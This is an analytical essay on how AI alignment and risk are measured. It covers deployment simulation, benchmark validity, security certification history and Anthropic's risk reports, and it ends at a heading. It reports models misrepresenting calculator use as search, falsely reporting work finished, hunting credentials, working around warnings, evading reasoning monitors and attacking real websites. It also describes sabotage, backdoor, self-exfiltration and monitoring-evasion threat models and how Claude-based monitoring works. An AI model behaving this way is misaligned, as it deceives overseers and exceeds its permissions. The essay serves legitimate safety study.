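Some errors were much larger. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, the full paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, reports the worst one for GPT-5.4. It concerned "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. The researchers forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

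The method was better at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. In 13 cases where a behaviour's rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the researchers could compare the method with OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused problems before. The method got the direction right in 12 of these cases, and the existing tests got it right in 7, about what chance would give.

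A forecast of a behaviour's rate has to beat the simple prediction that the rate will stay as it was with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation beat this prediction on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but by the researchers' main measure it was no better overall. It did better on 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but on only 3 of the other 9. This is useful because large changes matter most when deciding whether to release a model. But a developer doesn't know beforehand which rates will change that much, and so can't know which forecasts to trust.

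To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 on its own past conversations, where a perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates. Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated environment and the real one. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the main fault was in the software they used to generate the answers, and say they have since dealt with it.

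These checks can't catch a fault in the grader. If the grader misses half of a model's lies both before and after release, the forecast will look perfect even though both rates are half the true figure. The factor of 1.5 therefore measures how well OpenAI can predict its own flags. EPSS has a similar limit, since the same sensors supply both its training data and the data used to check its forecasts.

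Coding agents are harder to simulate than conversations. An agent may issue hundreds of commands that depend on files and servers that have since changed, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm that the developer wants to predict. Williams and colleagues used another model to simulate the tools' responses. They gave it the record of the original run, a copy of the code from that time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to network services. In the same kind of realism test later used for Sol, a judging model picked the simulated run as real 11.6 per cent of the time without these aids and 49.5 per cent with them, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

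A convincing simulation should give better forecasts, but this has not yet been shown for coding. When Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's coding work with GPT-5.4, the rates of misbehaviour were close to the real ones. But the factor of 1.5 comes entirely from ChatGPT conversations.

Outsiders can't repeat this with OpenAI's private records, so Williams and colleagues tried 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. With these, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44. They identified the better of two models on a given behaviour 63.9 per cent of the time, which is better than guessing but a weak basis for an independent ranking.

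### Thirty-four flags against seventy-three

In a deployment simulation of 54,218 past coding tasks, Astra drew 34 serious flags, or about one in 1,600 tasks, and Sol drew 73, or about one in 740. Both models faced the same tasks, so differences in the work don't explain the gap.

The ratio of the counts is 34/73, or 0.47. If the flags are independent, the usual 95 per cent interval for the logarithm of the ratio is

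ln(34/73) ± 1.96 × √(1/34 + 1/73).

Converted back, the interval runs from about 0.31 to 0.70. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain all of Astra's lead, but the true reduction could be anywhere from 30 to 69 per cent. The interval would be wider if the flags came in clusters, for example because one badly organised project produced ten of them.

It also leaves out errors in the simulation. If the simulation understated Astra's real rate by a factor of 1.5 and overstated Sol's by the same factor, the true ratio would be 0.47 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 1.05, and Astra would have no lead. That is unlikely, because a fault in the simulated tools would probably affect both models similarly, and then the ratio would hardly change even if both rates were wrong. So the evidence that Astra draws fewer serious flags than Sol in this kind of work is fairly strong, and stronger than the evidence for either rate.

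Although Astra improved on Sol in some other areas, it drew more flags for searching for credentials, the passwords and keys that give access to other systems. A company that keeps valuable keys where its coding agents can find them might reasonably prefer Sol, just as a buyer worried about stored files might choose the file server with the larger total attack surface for methods.

None of Astra's flags in the simulation's 54,218 tasks was in the highest severity category. By the rule of three, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of such events is 3/54,218, or about 1 in 18,000 tasks. The true number over ten million tasks may well be zero, but the simulation can't rule out about 550. If Astra did something disastrous once in 200,000 tasks on average, it would still have a 76 per cent chance of completing 54,218 tasks without doing so.

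Lowering the bound to one in ten million would take 30 million tasks without such an event. OpenAI says its method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest replaying risky situations more often than they occur and correcting for this afterwards. For example, if 1 per cent of tasks involve credentials, a developer could replay 50,000 of those tasks. If none ended in disaster, the developer could put the rate of disasters within that group below 3 in 50,000, which adds less than 1 in 1.6 million to the rate over all tasks. This bound doesn't cover disasters in the other 99 per cent, so the developer has to know which kinds of task are risky.

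### An event outside the sample

Records of past work are a poor guide to situations they do not include. In June 2026, OpenAI published findings on deployment simulation, based on ChatGPT conversations and its own employees' coding work, and warned that GPT-5.5 had proved more misaligned than GPT-5.4 in most categories of simulated coding. It also said that simulation could not replace red-teaming and other work on rare, severe risks. The next month, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an evaluation. A rate measured on employees' coding cannot be used to estimate how often agents in a hacking exercise will attack a company outside it.

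Rates per task also treat each failure as a separate event. But agents that share information can fail together, because once one finds a way out of a test, the others can follow. A hundred such failures in an afternoon would be closer to one event than to a hundred, and a rate averaged over millions of separate tasks would not show that they could happen all at once.

Events like this can make up most of the expected loss. Suppose each serious flag costs $1,000 to fix and a break-in at another company costs $10 million. At the rate in the simulation, Astra would draw about 6,300 serious flags in ten million tasks, costing $6.3 million. If one of those tasks led to a break-in, it would cost more than all the flags together, but a simulation of 54,218 tasks would have about a 0.5 per cent chance of including it.

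## Reviews of whether the scores are valid

Most of the measures described so far come with evidence from the people who proposed them. Other researchers have studied whole collections of measures to see whether the numbers mean what their makers claim, for security in 2009 and 2016, and more recently for tests of AI models.

### Security models that nobody checked

*Quantified Security Is a Weak Hypothesis* (Verendel, 2009) surveys some 90 works, published between 1981 and 2008, that represent security as a quantity. It sorts them by their view of security (for example, as a matter of economics or reliability), what they measured, what they assumed and how they were validated. Few of the works compared their results with data from real systems. Many also borrowed assumptions from other fields, for instance that failures are independent, without evidence that these hold when people attack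 computers.

Verendel concluded that the validity of most methods remained unclear, which is a weaker claim than saying they are wrong. For example, McQueen's formula for time-to-compromise, which dates from this period, is unvalidated but may still give roughly the right number of days.

Seven years later, Pendleton, Garcia-Lebron and Xu (2016) reported in *A Survey on Security Metrics* that the problem "stubbornly remains open". They grouped the metrics by whether they measure a system's vulnerabilities, its defences, the threats against it or the "situation", meaning the outcome when attacks meet defences. In principle, the first three together cause the fourth. If researchers could measure all four, they could check whether a metric of vulnerabilities or defences helps predict how many computers attackers take over.

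The outcome is also hard to observe. Pendleton and colleagues distinguish the true state of each computer, compromised or not, from the state that the defender sees. Suppose attackers control 20 of a company's 1,000 computers. Its detection software finds half of those and raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of the rest, so it flags about 20 computers, 10 correctly and about 10 falsely. The total is about right, but the software misses ten compromised computers. If the company buys better software that finds 90 per cent of compromised computers with the same rate of false alarms, the total rises to about 28, and the company looks less secure than before.

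Pendleton and colleagues also warn that reducing a system's attack surface does not always make the system safer, since uninstalling a security program reduces the attack surface too. Like Jansen, they found components easier to measure than whole systems. But even a component measure, such as the number of guesses a password withstands, depends on which cracking program the attacker uses.

### What a benchmark measures

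Psychologists faced this problem before computer scientists did. Nobody can observe a trait such as extraversion directly, so the maker of a personality test has to argue that its questions measure extraversion and not, say, willingness to please the examiner. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. A benchmark, which is a published set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers, is the AI equivalent of a personality test.

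*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviews the construct validity of benchmarks for language models. The team searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, most from 2018 to 2024, for new benchmarks. An AI model and then human experts screened the candidates, leaving 445. For each benchmark, 29 experts recorded what its makers claimed it measured, which tasks it used, how those were scored and what the makers concluded.

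Almost all the papers had at least one weakness. Of those that defined the property they were measuring, 48 per cent used a definition that experts dispute. Bean and colleagues single out alignment benchmarks (8 per cent of the collection) because these often target contested properties such as "harmlessness". Fewer than 10 per cent of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53 per cent of the papers offered any evidence that their benchmark was valid.

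Only 16 per cent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Such checks matter when scores are close. If one model gets 80 per cent on a test of 200 questions and another gets 77, the standard error of the difference is about four points, so the three-point lead could easily be luck.

The choice of questions can also make a score misleading. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics exam taken without a calculator. The examiners picked numbers that are easy to work with, so a high score does not show that a model can handle larger ones. A test of honesty could mislead in the same way if it included only lies that are easy for a grader to spot.

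Two people reviewed 46 of the papers independently, and their average agreement was 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. On a question with two possible answers, that would mean agreeing about 76 per cent of the time. The review's exact percentages are therefore less reliable than its general finding. The review covers published academic benchmarks, not the tests that companies write for their own system cards. Those tests may be better or worse, but outsiders usually have less information for judging them.

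According to Ryan, in *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic objects to judging safety by refusal rates alone, a simple case of low validity. A model that refused every question about suicide would score well but fail a person in crisis who needed support or directions to human help. Anthropic recommends measuring both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. This describes the model better, but it replaces one number with two, and a stricter model may do better on the first and worse on the second.

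### Safety scores that rise with ability

A valid test of a property should agree with other tests of that property (convergent validity) and should not mainly reflect a different one (discriminant validity). *Measuring what Matters* treats both as parts of construct validity, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) adapts them to examine 56 AI benchmarks. General ability is an obvious alternative explanation for a high score on a safety test.

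In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) tested whether safety benchmarks overlap with measures of general capability. They combined models' scores on ordinary tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation among models as possible. They then checked how strongly each safety benchmark correlated with that score. Many correlated strongly, so a developer could train a larger model, see its safety scores rise and report progress on safety without having worked on it.

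A test might ask factual questions and count wrong answers as dishonest. A model that gives the wrong year for a treaty may be lying or may not know the year. If a larger model knows more dates, its score will rise even if it is just as willing to lie. Some of the overlap between capability and safety may be real, though. A model that understands instructions better will probably delete the wrong file less often, and its users will benefit whatever the reason. The overlap is a problem mainly when someone uses the score to predict whether a model will give an answer it knows when it has a reason not to.

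The models that Ren and colleagues studied are now old, and later work suggests that the overlap varies by type of failure. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) collects published results on how failures change as models grow. Several studies found that larger models were more sycophantic, or more inclined to tell users what they want to hear. Others found them better at judging how likely their own answers were to be right. In one study, accuracy rose with size but honesty did not. These mixed results are consistent with AISI's finding that general capability explained only about 10 per cent of the variation in resistance to attacks.

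Canale then measured how much training it takes to correct each kind of failure. For a failure of type r in a model of size N, the formula is

B_r(N) = a_r N^(α_r),

where B_r is the effort needed to bring the failure rate below a fixed target, a_r is a constant and α_r says how quickly the effort grows with size. In a pilot on freely available models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), α was −0.05 for false answers and 0.48 for risky attitudes that the models professed. For a model ten times as large, the effort would fall by about a tenth in the first case and triple in the second. For sycophancy the estimate was 0.89, which would mean nearly eight times the effort, but it was too uncertain for Canale to say whether the effort grows more slowly than the model.

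These are early results from a single researcher who used one training method for each failure, and Canale does not claim that they apply to the most advanced models. But they are a reason to doubt that alignment is a single property that rises or falls with size. If alignment isn't a single property, the average of several safety scores could improve from one model to the next while one kind of failure gets steadily worse.

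### Profiles in place of a total

In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) propose that developers publish profiles instead of single alignment scores. A profile reports different kinds of result separately and records how each was obtained, for example from single answers, longer conversations or a system in use.

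Their reason is that a model's behaviour depends on more than the model. They write it as

B = f(M, S, C),

where M is the trained model, S is the software and instructions around it, and C is the context, including the users and whoever supervises the work. They imagine two hospitals that use the same model. One passes a doctor's question about a drug interaction straight to the model and returns the first answer. The other makes the model ask about the patient's history, allergies and current medicines first. The second system is safer, but a test of the model alone would give both the same score.

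Vishwarupe and colleagues had two trained raters examine what 16 benchmarks cover. None of the benchmarks gave credit for helping users check an answer, for example by citing sources or pointing out uncertain assumptions. The raters agreed closely, but the result depends partly on which benchmarks they examined. The main group was mostly tests of chatbots' answers and conversations. OpenAI's tests of whether a model admits that a search tool was broken come closer to what the researchers found missing.

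They also ran an experiment with three leading models and four versions of the surrounding instructions. One version, which explicitly told the model to help users verify its answers, raised one model to the top of the scale for this quality and had no measurable effect on another. The size of such effects is uncertain, because the 180 transcripts included an average of only 15 for each combination of model and instructions. But a large difference in effect between models can change their ranking. Suppose that, without the extra instructions, model X supports its claims in 20 per cent of answers and model Y in 50 per cent. If the instructions raise X to 100 per cent and leave Y at 50, which model is better depends on whether a product includes those instructions.

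OpenAI's simulated offices showed a milder version of this. The policy on asking for confirmation more than halved Sol's rate of bad outcomes but hardly changed Astra's. A profile would show both results but leave the customer to choose a model, just as three separate totals for a file server's attack surface left the choice to the buyer.

### Ranking two models without weights

In one case a profile does settle the order. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the failure rates of models A and B on test i, and let wᵢ be the weight of that test, which can't be negative. The difference between the models' weighted totals is

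w₁(b₁ − a₁) + w₂(b₂ − a₂) + w₃(b₃ − a₃) + … .

If A fails no more often than B on any test, A's total is no worse than B's whatever the weights are, so people who disagree about which failures matter most can still agree on the order. But if B does better on even one test, a large enough weight on that test will put B ahead.

Here are two imaginary models with three tests:

| Failure, as a percentage of runs (illustrative) | Model A | Model B |
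|---|---|---|
| Falsely reporting that work is finished | 2 | 6 |
| Working around a warning | 10 | 20 |
| Searching for passwords without permission | 3 | 1 |
| Average with equal weights | 5 | 9 |

With equal weights, A looks much more aligned. Now suppose a customer expects a false report to cost $50, an ignored warning $10 and a password search $1,000. If the customer gives each model one task of each kind, the expected cost is $1 + $1 + $30 = $32 for A and $3 + $2 + $10 = $15 for B, so this customer should prefer B. Both weightings are reasonable. Someone might use equal weights for lack of anything better, and the second weighting uses the customer's estimate of the damage.

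If the first two tests each have a weight of 1, A leads by 4 + 10 = 14 points on them and B leads by 2 points on the third, so the models tie when the third test has a weight of 7, and B ranks higher above that. A developer could therefore say that A is more aligned unless a password search is more than seven times as bad as each of the other failures. This claim is less impressive than "more aligned", but readers could compare it with their own situation.

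An unweighted average has the same problem, because it depends on how many tests there are of each kind. If the developer replaced the password test with eight very similar ones, and each model had the same rate on them as on the original, the average over ten tests would be 3.6 per cent for A and 3.4 per cent for B, so their order would change even though the models had not.

A model is also less likely to win every test when there are more of them. Suppose model A has a 90 per cent chance of beating model B on any given test. If the tests are independent, A has a 53 per cent chance of winning all of six but only a 12 per cent chance of winning all of twenty. A company that publishes results from few tests is therefore more likely to be able to report winning all of them than one that publishes many. Some losses in a long list will be small enough to be due to chance, and a developer could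 reasonably disregard those if it also published the uncertainty.

Astra did worse than Sol on some tests. It drew more flags for credential searches in OpenAI's simulation and completed more supply-chain attacks in AISI's. On six tests that Astra won, covering planted targets, the message board, blocked commands, falsified labels, office work and warnings, its leads add up to about 209 percentage points. Sol's lead in AISI's later figures is 22.9 points. If the six tests have equal weight, Sol comes out ahead once a supply-chain attack counts about nine times as much as each of the other failures.

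Many people would think an attack on strangers' software is more than nine times as bad as working around a low-stakes warning, but they might not think such an attack is nine times as bad as attacking a planted target, which in real use could be another company's server. The weights would also have to reflect how often each situation comes up in use.

Some measurements don't belong in a weighted sum of failures because they mainly affect how much the other scores can be trusted. OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra, quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning in some tests. Counting these as two more failures would lower the total without showing that the other scores are less trustworthy.

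### Failures outside every test

A system can pass every test that has been written and still have failures that those tests don't cover. Canale illustrates this with a toy model in which alignment is the share of a system's failures that its developer has corrected. At the start, the developer has corrected all 15 of the failures it can detect, and two more remain hidden. Observed alignment is 100 per cent, but true alignment is 15/17, or 88 per cent. An audit that finds each hidden failure with a probability of 80 per cent would find 1.6 of them on average, which gives an estimate of about 90 per cent. If the audit raises no false alarms, its estimate can't be lower than true alignment.

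The pilot included a real example with a planted backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. When Canale knew the trigger, 128 to 256 training examples were enough to remove the behaviour. Safety training without knowledge of the trigger failed to remove the behaviour from four of the five model sizes tested.

Hidden behaviour of this kind limits comparisons as well as single scores. If model A beats model B on every test but has a backdoor that B lacks, B may be safer. The developer could not see this in the results, and reweighting the existing tests would not correct it.

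### What "more aligned" should mean

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) acknowledges that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", the company means that "it scored better on a set of evals someone built", and that the claim is only as sound as those tests. This definition makes the claim easy to check, but it gives readers a reason to care only if the scores predict something about harm.

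OpenAI starts from the property of alignment and treats the tests as evidence for it. Its December post on measuring alignment says that nobody can claim progress in alignment without being able to measure it. The aim, it says, is to understand how far people can trust a model to behave as intended "across every situation it might encounter". Since no developer can test a model in every situation, OpenAI relies on proxies, and it calls how well they generalise to unfamiliar situations a central research question. On this account, "more aligned" is a conclusion about untested situations drawn from tested ones. That conclusion could be correct, but readers need to know how far it goes beyond what was tested.

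Zvi Mowshowitz wants developers to say that a model is "better on the evals" when that is what they mean. By a similar rule of thumb in medicine, a company that has shown that its drug lowers blood pressure should claim only that until a trial shows that the drug also prevents strokes. Mowshowitz also expects evaluations to become more misleading over time, which would widen the gap between scoring better and being more aligned.

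A researcher at OpenAI replied that Astra is in some real sense more aligned than Sol. Astra could be more aligned without being better in every respect, just as a person can be more honest than a colleague and still tell a lie that the colleague would not have told. If Astra has learned a general habit of respecting its users' limits, that would explain why it did better on so many different tests, and describing it only as "better on the evals" would leave out that habit.

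Researchers could partly test whether there is such a habit by giving ten alignment tests to a few dozen models and checking whether those that do well on one also do well on the others, after allowing for general ability. If they do, a model's results on nine tests would help to predict its result on the tenth, and calling one model more aligned than another would be informative. If they don't, an overall score could still be calculated, but it would be little help in predicting how a model would do on a new test. The mixed trends that Canale collected are some evidence against a single underlying property, though most come from comparing models of different sizes rather than models with different kinds of alignment training.

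Such a study would still not supply the weights. It could show that false reports and password searches tend to occur together, but not how many false reports are as bad as one stolen password.

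## Expert judgements of overall risk

Test results don't come with weights for combining them, so someone has to read all the evidence and make an overall judgement. Governments have bought computer systems based on such judgements since the 1980s. AI developers now publish judgements of their own models, using terms such as "very low" and "low".

### Certificates without a measure of strength

The US Defense Department published its criteria for evaluating computer systems, nicknamed the Orange Book after the colour of its cover, in 1983 and revised them in 1985. Government evaluators used them to put each system into one of seven classes.

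| Class | What the evaluators looked for |
|---|---|
| D | Nothing that would qualify the system for a higher class |
| C1 | Users log in and can keep others out of their files |
| C2 | The system also records which user did what |
| B1 | Data carry labels such as "secret", which the system enforces whatever a file's owner wants |
| B2 | The maker has a formal model of the security rules and has searched for hidden ways to leak data |
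| B3 | The code that enforces the rules is small enough to analyse and test thoroughly |
| A1 | The same as B3, plus a mathematical check of the design |

Yee (2001), in *Security Metrology and the Monty Hall Problem*, objects that a class shows only whether a system has certain features, not whether they work, because a programming error may let an attacker bypass them. The objection applies most to the lower classes, whereas A1 differs from B3 only in requiring better evidence about the design. The classes therefore mix how much protection the designers intended with how strong the reasons are to think they achieved it.

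The Common Criteria, the international scheme that succeeded the Orange Book in the late 1990s, separate what a product claims to protect from how thoroughly that claim is checked. The maker first states what the product protects, against which threats and under what assumptions. Evaluators then check that claim at one of seven evaluation assurance levels. At EAL1 they mostly test the product's functions against its documentation. At EAL4 they also study the detailed design and at least some of the source code, and at EAL7 the maker must supply a formal design with mathematical proofs. Evaluators also test the claim by trying to break in, and at higher levels they assume a more capable attacker.

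Yee describes the scheme as an attempt to measure the "error bounds" of the claimed security. A forecast of 10 to 12 degrees is more precise than one of 15 to 25, but it predicts a colder day. Similarly, a simple product can reach a high assurance level with very few security claims. Some data diodes, which let data through in only one direction, have reached EAL7. An operating system certified at EAL4 has many more claims, each backed by less thorough evidence.

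Windows 2000 received an EAL4 certificate in October 2002. The certificate assumed that users were not hostile and covered only accidental or casual attempts to get past the system's security. In August 2003 the Blaster worm spread through a flaw in Windows 2000 and Windows XP that let an attacker run programs on a machine without logging in. Microsoft had not claimed that the system would resist a determined outsider, so the certificate was not exactly false. But a buyer who took EAL4 as a measure of how well the system resisted attack would have been badly misled.

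Jansen distinguishes a security mechanism's correctness, meaning that it does what its designers intended, from its effectiveness, meaning that it withstands attack. Evaluators assess both largely by reasoning instead of direct measurement. They also make simplifying assumptions, for example that a system communicates only with others under the same management. Each update also changes the product, so anyone who installed the patch against Blaster no longer had quite the same software that the evaluators had examined.

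### Arguments that a system is safe enough

Operators of nuclear plants and oil platforms often have to present a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. An oil company might claim that a platform's crew would survive a gas fire. It would support this with narrower claims, for example that the alarms sound within ten seconds and that the shelter stays habitable for two hours, and give test results for each. A critic can then object to a particular step, which is hard to do when given only a grade.

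The people who write a safety case usually want to conclude that the system is safe. In 2006 a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave's official inquiry found in 2009 that the people who prepared the safety case had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and had treated the case as paperwork.

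Anthropic's risk reports are similar in form to safety cases. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) wrote the first, a pilot that covered the models in use that summer. They concluded that the risk that misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a later catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible".

### The case for Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) covers Claude Mythos Preview, which the company's staff were already using widely to write code and generate data. It assesses the risk that the model might tamper with Anthropic's systems or decisions in a way that makes later disasters more likely. The report considers six ways this could happen. The model could do poor safety research on purpose, or sabotage a few important experiments. It could also hide backdoors in code, poison the training data of later models, copy itself to an outside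 server, or run a copy of itself inside Anthropic without the usual safeguards. The report does not cover honest mistakes or deliberate misuse by people.

To do harm by any of these routes, the model must attempt it and succeed. The chance of harm is therefore

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt).

For the first factor, Anthropic first cites its experience with earlier models, which had shown no signs of hidden goals in use. It gives this less weight than before because Mythos Preview was a bigger advance than previous releases. Anthropic also searched its training tasks for any that might reward the pursuit of power. An early version of Mythos Preview graded the tasks and gave none more than 18 out of 100. Staff also reviewed every task that scored above 5, which helps address the apparent risk of relying on the model to check its own training.

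Tests and internal use showed that Mythos Preview occasionally got round obstacles by ignoring instructions, which is worrying. Anthropic's monitoring found it being dishonest about this or making it harder to notice in fewer than one in 500,000 of its outputs. The severe cases all involved earlier versions of the model.

A model with hidden aims might have concealed them from these tests, so Anthropic also measured how well Mythos Preview could hide what it was doing. In one exercise, the model sometimes completed a secret side task undetected even while writing out long reasoning, which no earlier model had managed, though its success rate was low. Anthropic concludes with "moderate confidence" that the model would not attempt any of the six routes.

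Anthropic has also tested its auditors by giving them models trained to misbehave. In the most recent exercise, the model put bugs into code only after several sessions with the same memory file. The audit missed this behaviour, but Anthropic's separate monitoring of models at work detected it. Audits in earlier exercises had found the misaligned models.

Anthropic relies mainly on that monitoring for the second factor, the chance of success. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads records of Mythos Preview's work and passes the most suspicious to researchers, who read about 50 of them a week. Anthropic knows of gaps in the system but doubts that Mythos Preview could find and exploit them.

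It also expects that a model which attacked once would probably attack again, giving the monitors another chance. If the model has n good opportunities and attacks at each with probability p, the chance of exactly one attack is

np(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹.

If a model independently attacks with probability p at each of n opportunities, the chance of exactly one attack is greatest when p = 1/n, and is then about 37 per cent when n is large. Anthropic infers that the model will more probably attack either never or at least twice, but these are very different outcomes. At p = 1/n, there is about a 37 per cent chance of no attack, a 37 per cent chance of one and a 26 per cent chance of two or more. If the model attacks at all, there is a 58 per cent chance that it does so only once, and this chance is higher for a model that attacks more rarely. So the calculation puts an upper limit on the chance of exactly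 one attack, but it doesn't show that a first attack will probably be followed by a second.

Anthropic then lists its reasons for thinking each route unlikely to cause major harm, and grades 11 of the 21 reasons "moderate" and the other 10 "weak". Several weak reasons can together make a strong case. If, for illustration, a moderate reason removed 90 per cent of a risk and a weak one removed half, the three moderate reasons Anthropic gives against hidden backdoors would leave a thousandth of the risk (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The one moderate and three weak reasons it gives against a rogue internal copy would leave an eightieth.

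These products assume that the reasons are independent, but several of the reasons rest on the same belief, that Mythos Preview can't reliably hide what it is doing. If there is a 5 per cent chance that this belief is wrong, and all three reasons against backdoors would then fail, about 5 per cent of the risk remains instead of 0.1 per cent.

Anthropic's verdict is that the overall risk is "very low, but higher than for previous models".

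### Better aligned and more dangerous

In the same report, Anthropic calls Mythos Preview the best-aligned model it had released. It compares the model to an experienced mountain guide. Such a guide may be more careful than a novice but put clients in more danger, because people hire experienced guides for harder climbs.

The comparison works because alignment concerns how a model tends to behave, while risk also depends on what it can do and what people let it do. A simple formula for expected harm is

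H = N × p × u × L,

where N is the number of tasks the model does without close supervision, p is the chance that it seriously misbehaves on a task, u is the share of misbehaviour that gets past the safeguards, and L is the average damage when that happens. Better alignment lowers p. Greater skill can raise u, and wider access can raise L.

| Illustrative figures | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
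| Unsupervised tasks a day | 1,000 | 3,000 |
| Chance of misbehaviour per task | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Share that gets past the safeguards | 10% | 20% |
| Average damage | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected damage a day | $1,000 | $3,000 |

The newer model misbehaves a quarter as often, but its expected damage per day is three times as high because people give it more work. The expected damage per task is $1 for both models, so a customer who gives the newer model the same number of tasks is no worse off. To bring the total back to $1,000 a day, the developer would have to reduce misbehaviour to one task in 12,000 or improve the safeguards.

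Better alignment can cause that increase. Anthropic reports that because Mythos Preview seemed so reliable, staff used it more broadly, often with more access and less supervision than earlier models. The company concludes that safeguards must improve faster as capabilities grow, since keeping them at the same standard would let the risk rise. It gives no estimates for the quantities in such a formula, so its view that risk rose overall is a judgement.

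### What outside reviewers accepted

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, has reviewed several of Anthropic's arguments. Its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) drew on drafts that included material Anthropic withheld from the public. Such access helps with a dilemma Yee described in 2001. If testers publish a system's weaknesses, they help the next attacker, but if they keep them secret, nobody else can use the findings to compare systems. Anthropic admits that its monitoring relies significantly on models not knowing how it works.

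In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, the model before Mythos Preview. It agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, but found several of the supporting claims weak. It also worried that the model's awareness of being tested had made the alignment assessment less sensitive. METR knew of some minor misaligned behaviour that the assessment had missed, and suspected there might be more.

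Two months later, METR (2026) was harsher about a different argument, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR thought Anthropic's survey of staff who used the model provided little evidence because it had too few respondents, poor framing and overly coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on Anthropic's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests and because nobody had reported the model automating any key field since its release.

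Both reviews thus relied partly on what happened after release. This seems reasonable for Opus 4.6, since a model that could automate a whole field of research would probably have done so visibly. But a developer deciding whether to release a model doesn't have that evidence yet. A few weeks without incident are also weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, as the Nimrod's 30 years of flying showed. Neither review covers Mythos Preview, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* states this explicitly.

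### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's ratings used the same two words for ten months before they changed.

| Date | Subject | Misalignment risk |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Models in use that summer | Very low, but not fully negligible |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Very low but not negligible |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Very low, but higher than for previous models |
| June 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Very low, though higher than for previous Sonnet models |
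| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | Very low, but higher than for models before Mythos Preview |
| August 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model | Low |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Sonnet 5 and the April report both describe a rise in risk that was too small to change the "very low" rating. That category is evidently wide, but Anthropic doesn't say how wide. If it ran from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, the risk could grow a hundredfold and still be rated "very low".

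The July rating for Opus 5 rests mainly on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had already rated as very low risk. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 notes that the model is no more capable overall than Fable 5 and has no new worrying traits. Comparison is an efficient way to rate a weaker model, but any mistake about Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5. The wording in the table comes from thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*.

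Three weeks later, on 14 August, Anthropic raised its broader estimate to "low". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* quotes the company's report as giving a slightly different reason: Anthropic had become less certain, although its argument pointed to a very low risk.

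The two reasons are compatible, because unexpected incidents should make people less sure of an argument that did not predict them. Doubt about an argument can also raise the expected risk by itself. Suppose a risk is 1 in 10,000 if an argument is right, but there is a 5 per cent chance that the argument is wrong and the risk is 1 in 100. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.01, or about 1 in 1,700, almost six times the original figure.

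Some of the new information bore directly on the claim that Anthropic would notice if its models misbehaved. Mowshowitz writes that in 141,006 runs of an evaluation, a model had internet access that Anthropic had not intended. Models attacked real websites in three incidents, and Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports another lapse, which lasted eleven months. It concerns misuse, but it shows how an assessor can give credit for a safeguard that is switched off.

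A rating can also move because its scope has changed. Anthropic's February threat model included innocent mistakes in high-stakes situations, but its April one left out honest mistakes. By August, Anthropic had added two routes to harm, through other AI developers and through governments. The July rating was for Opus 5, which the August rating did not cover because the August report stopped at 15 July, before Opus 5's release. The earlier "very low" and later "low" ratings therefore measure different things.

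Anthropic could make a change in its risk rating easier to interpret by stating in advance what would cause it. It might commit to raising the rating if its auditors miss two planted models in a row, or if a model escapes a test environment unnoticed. Mowshowitz doubts that companies would keep to such rules and expects them to revise a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless.

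### Putting numbers on the words

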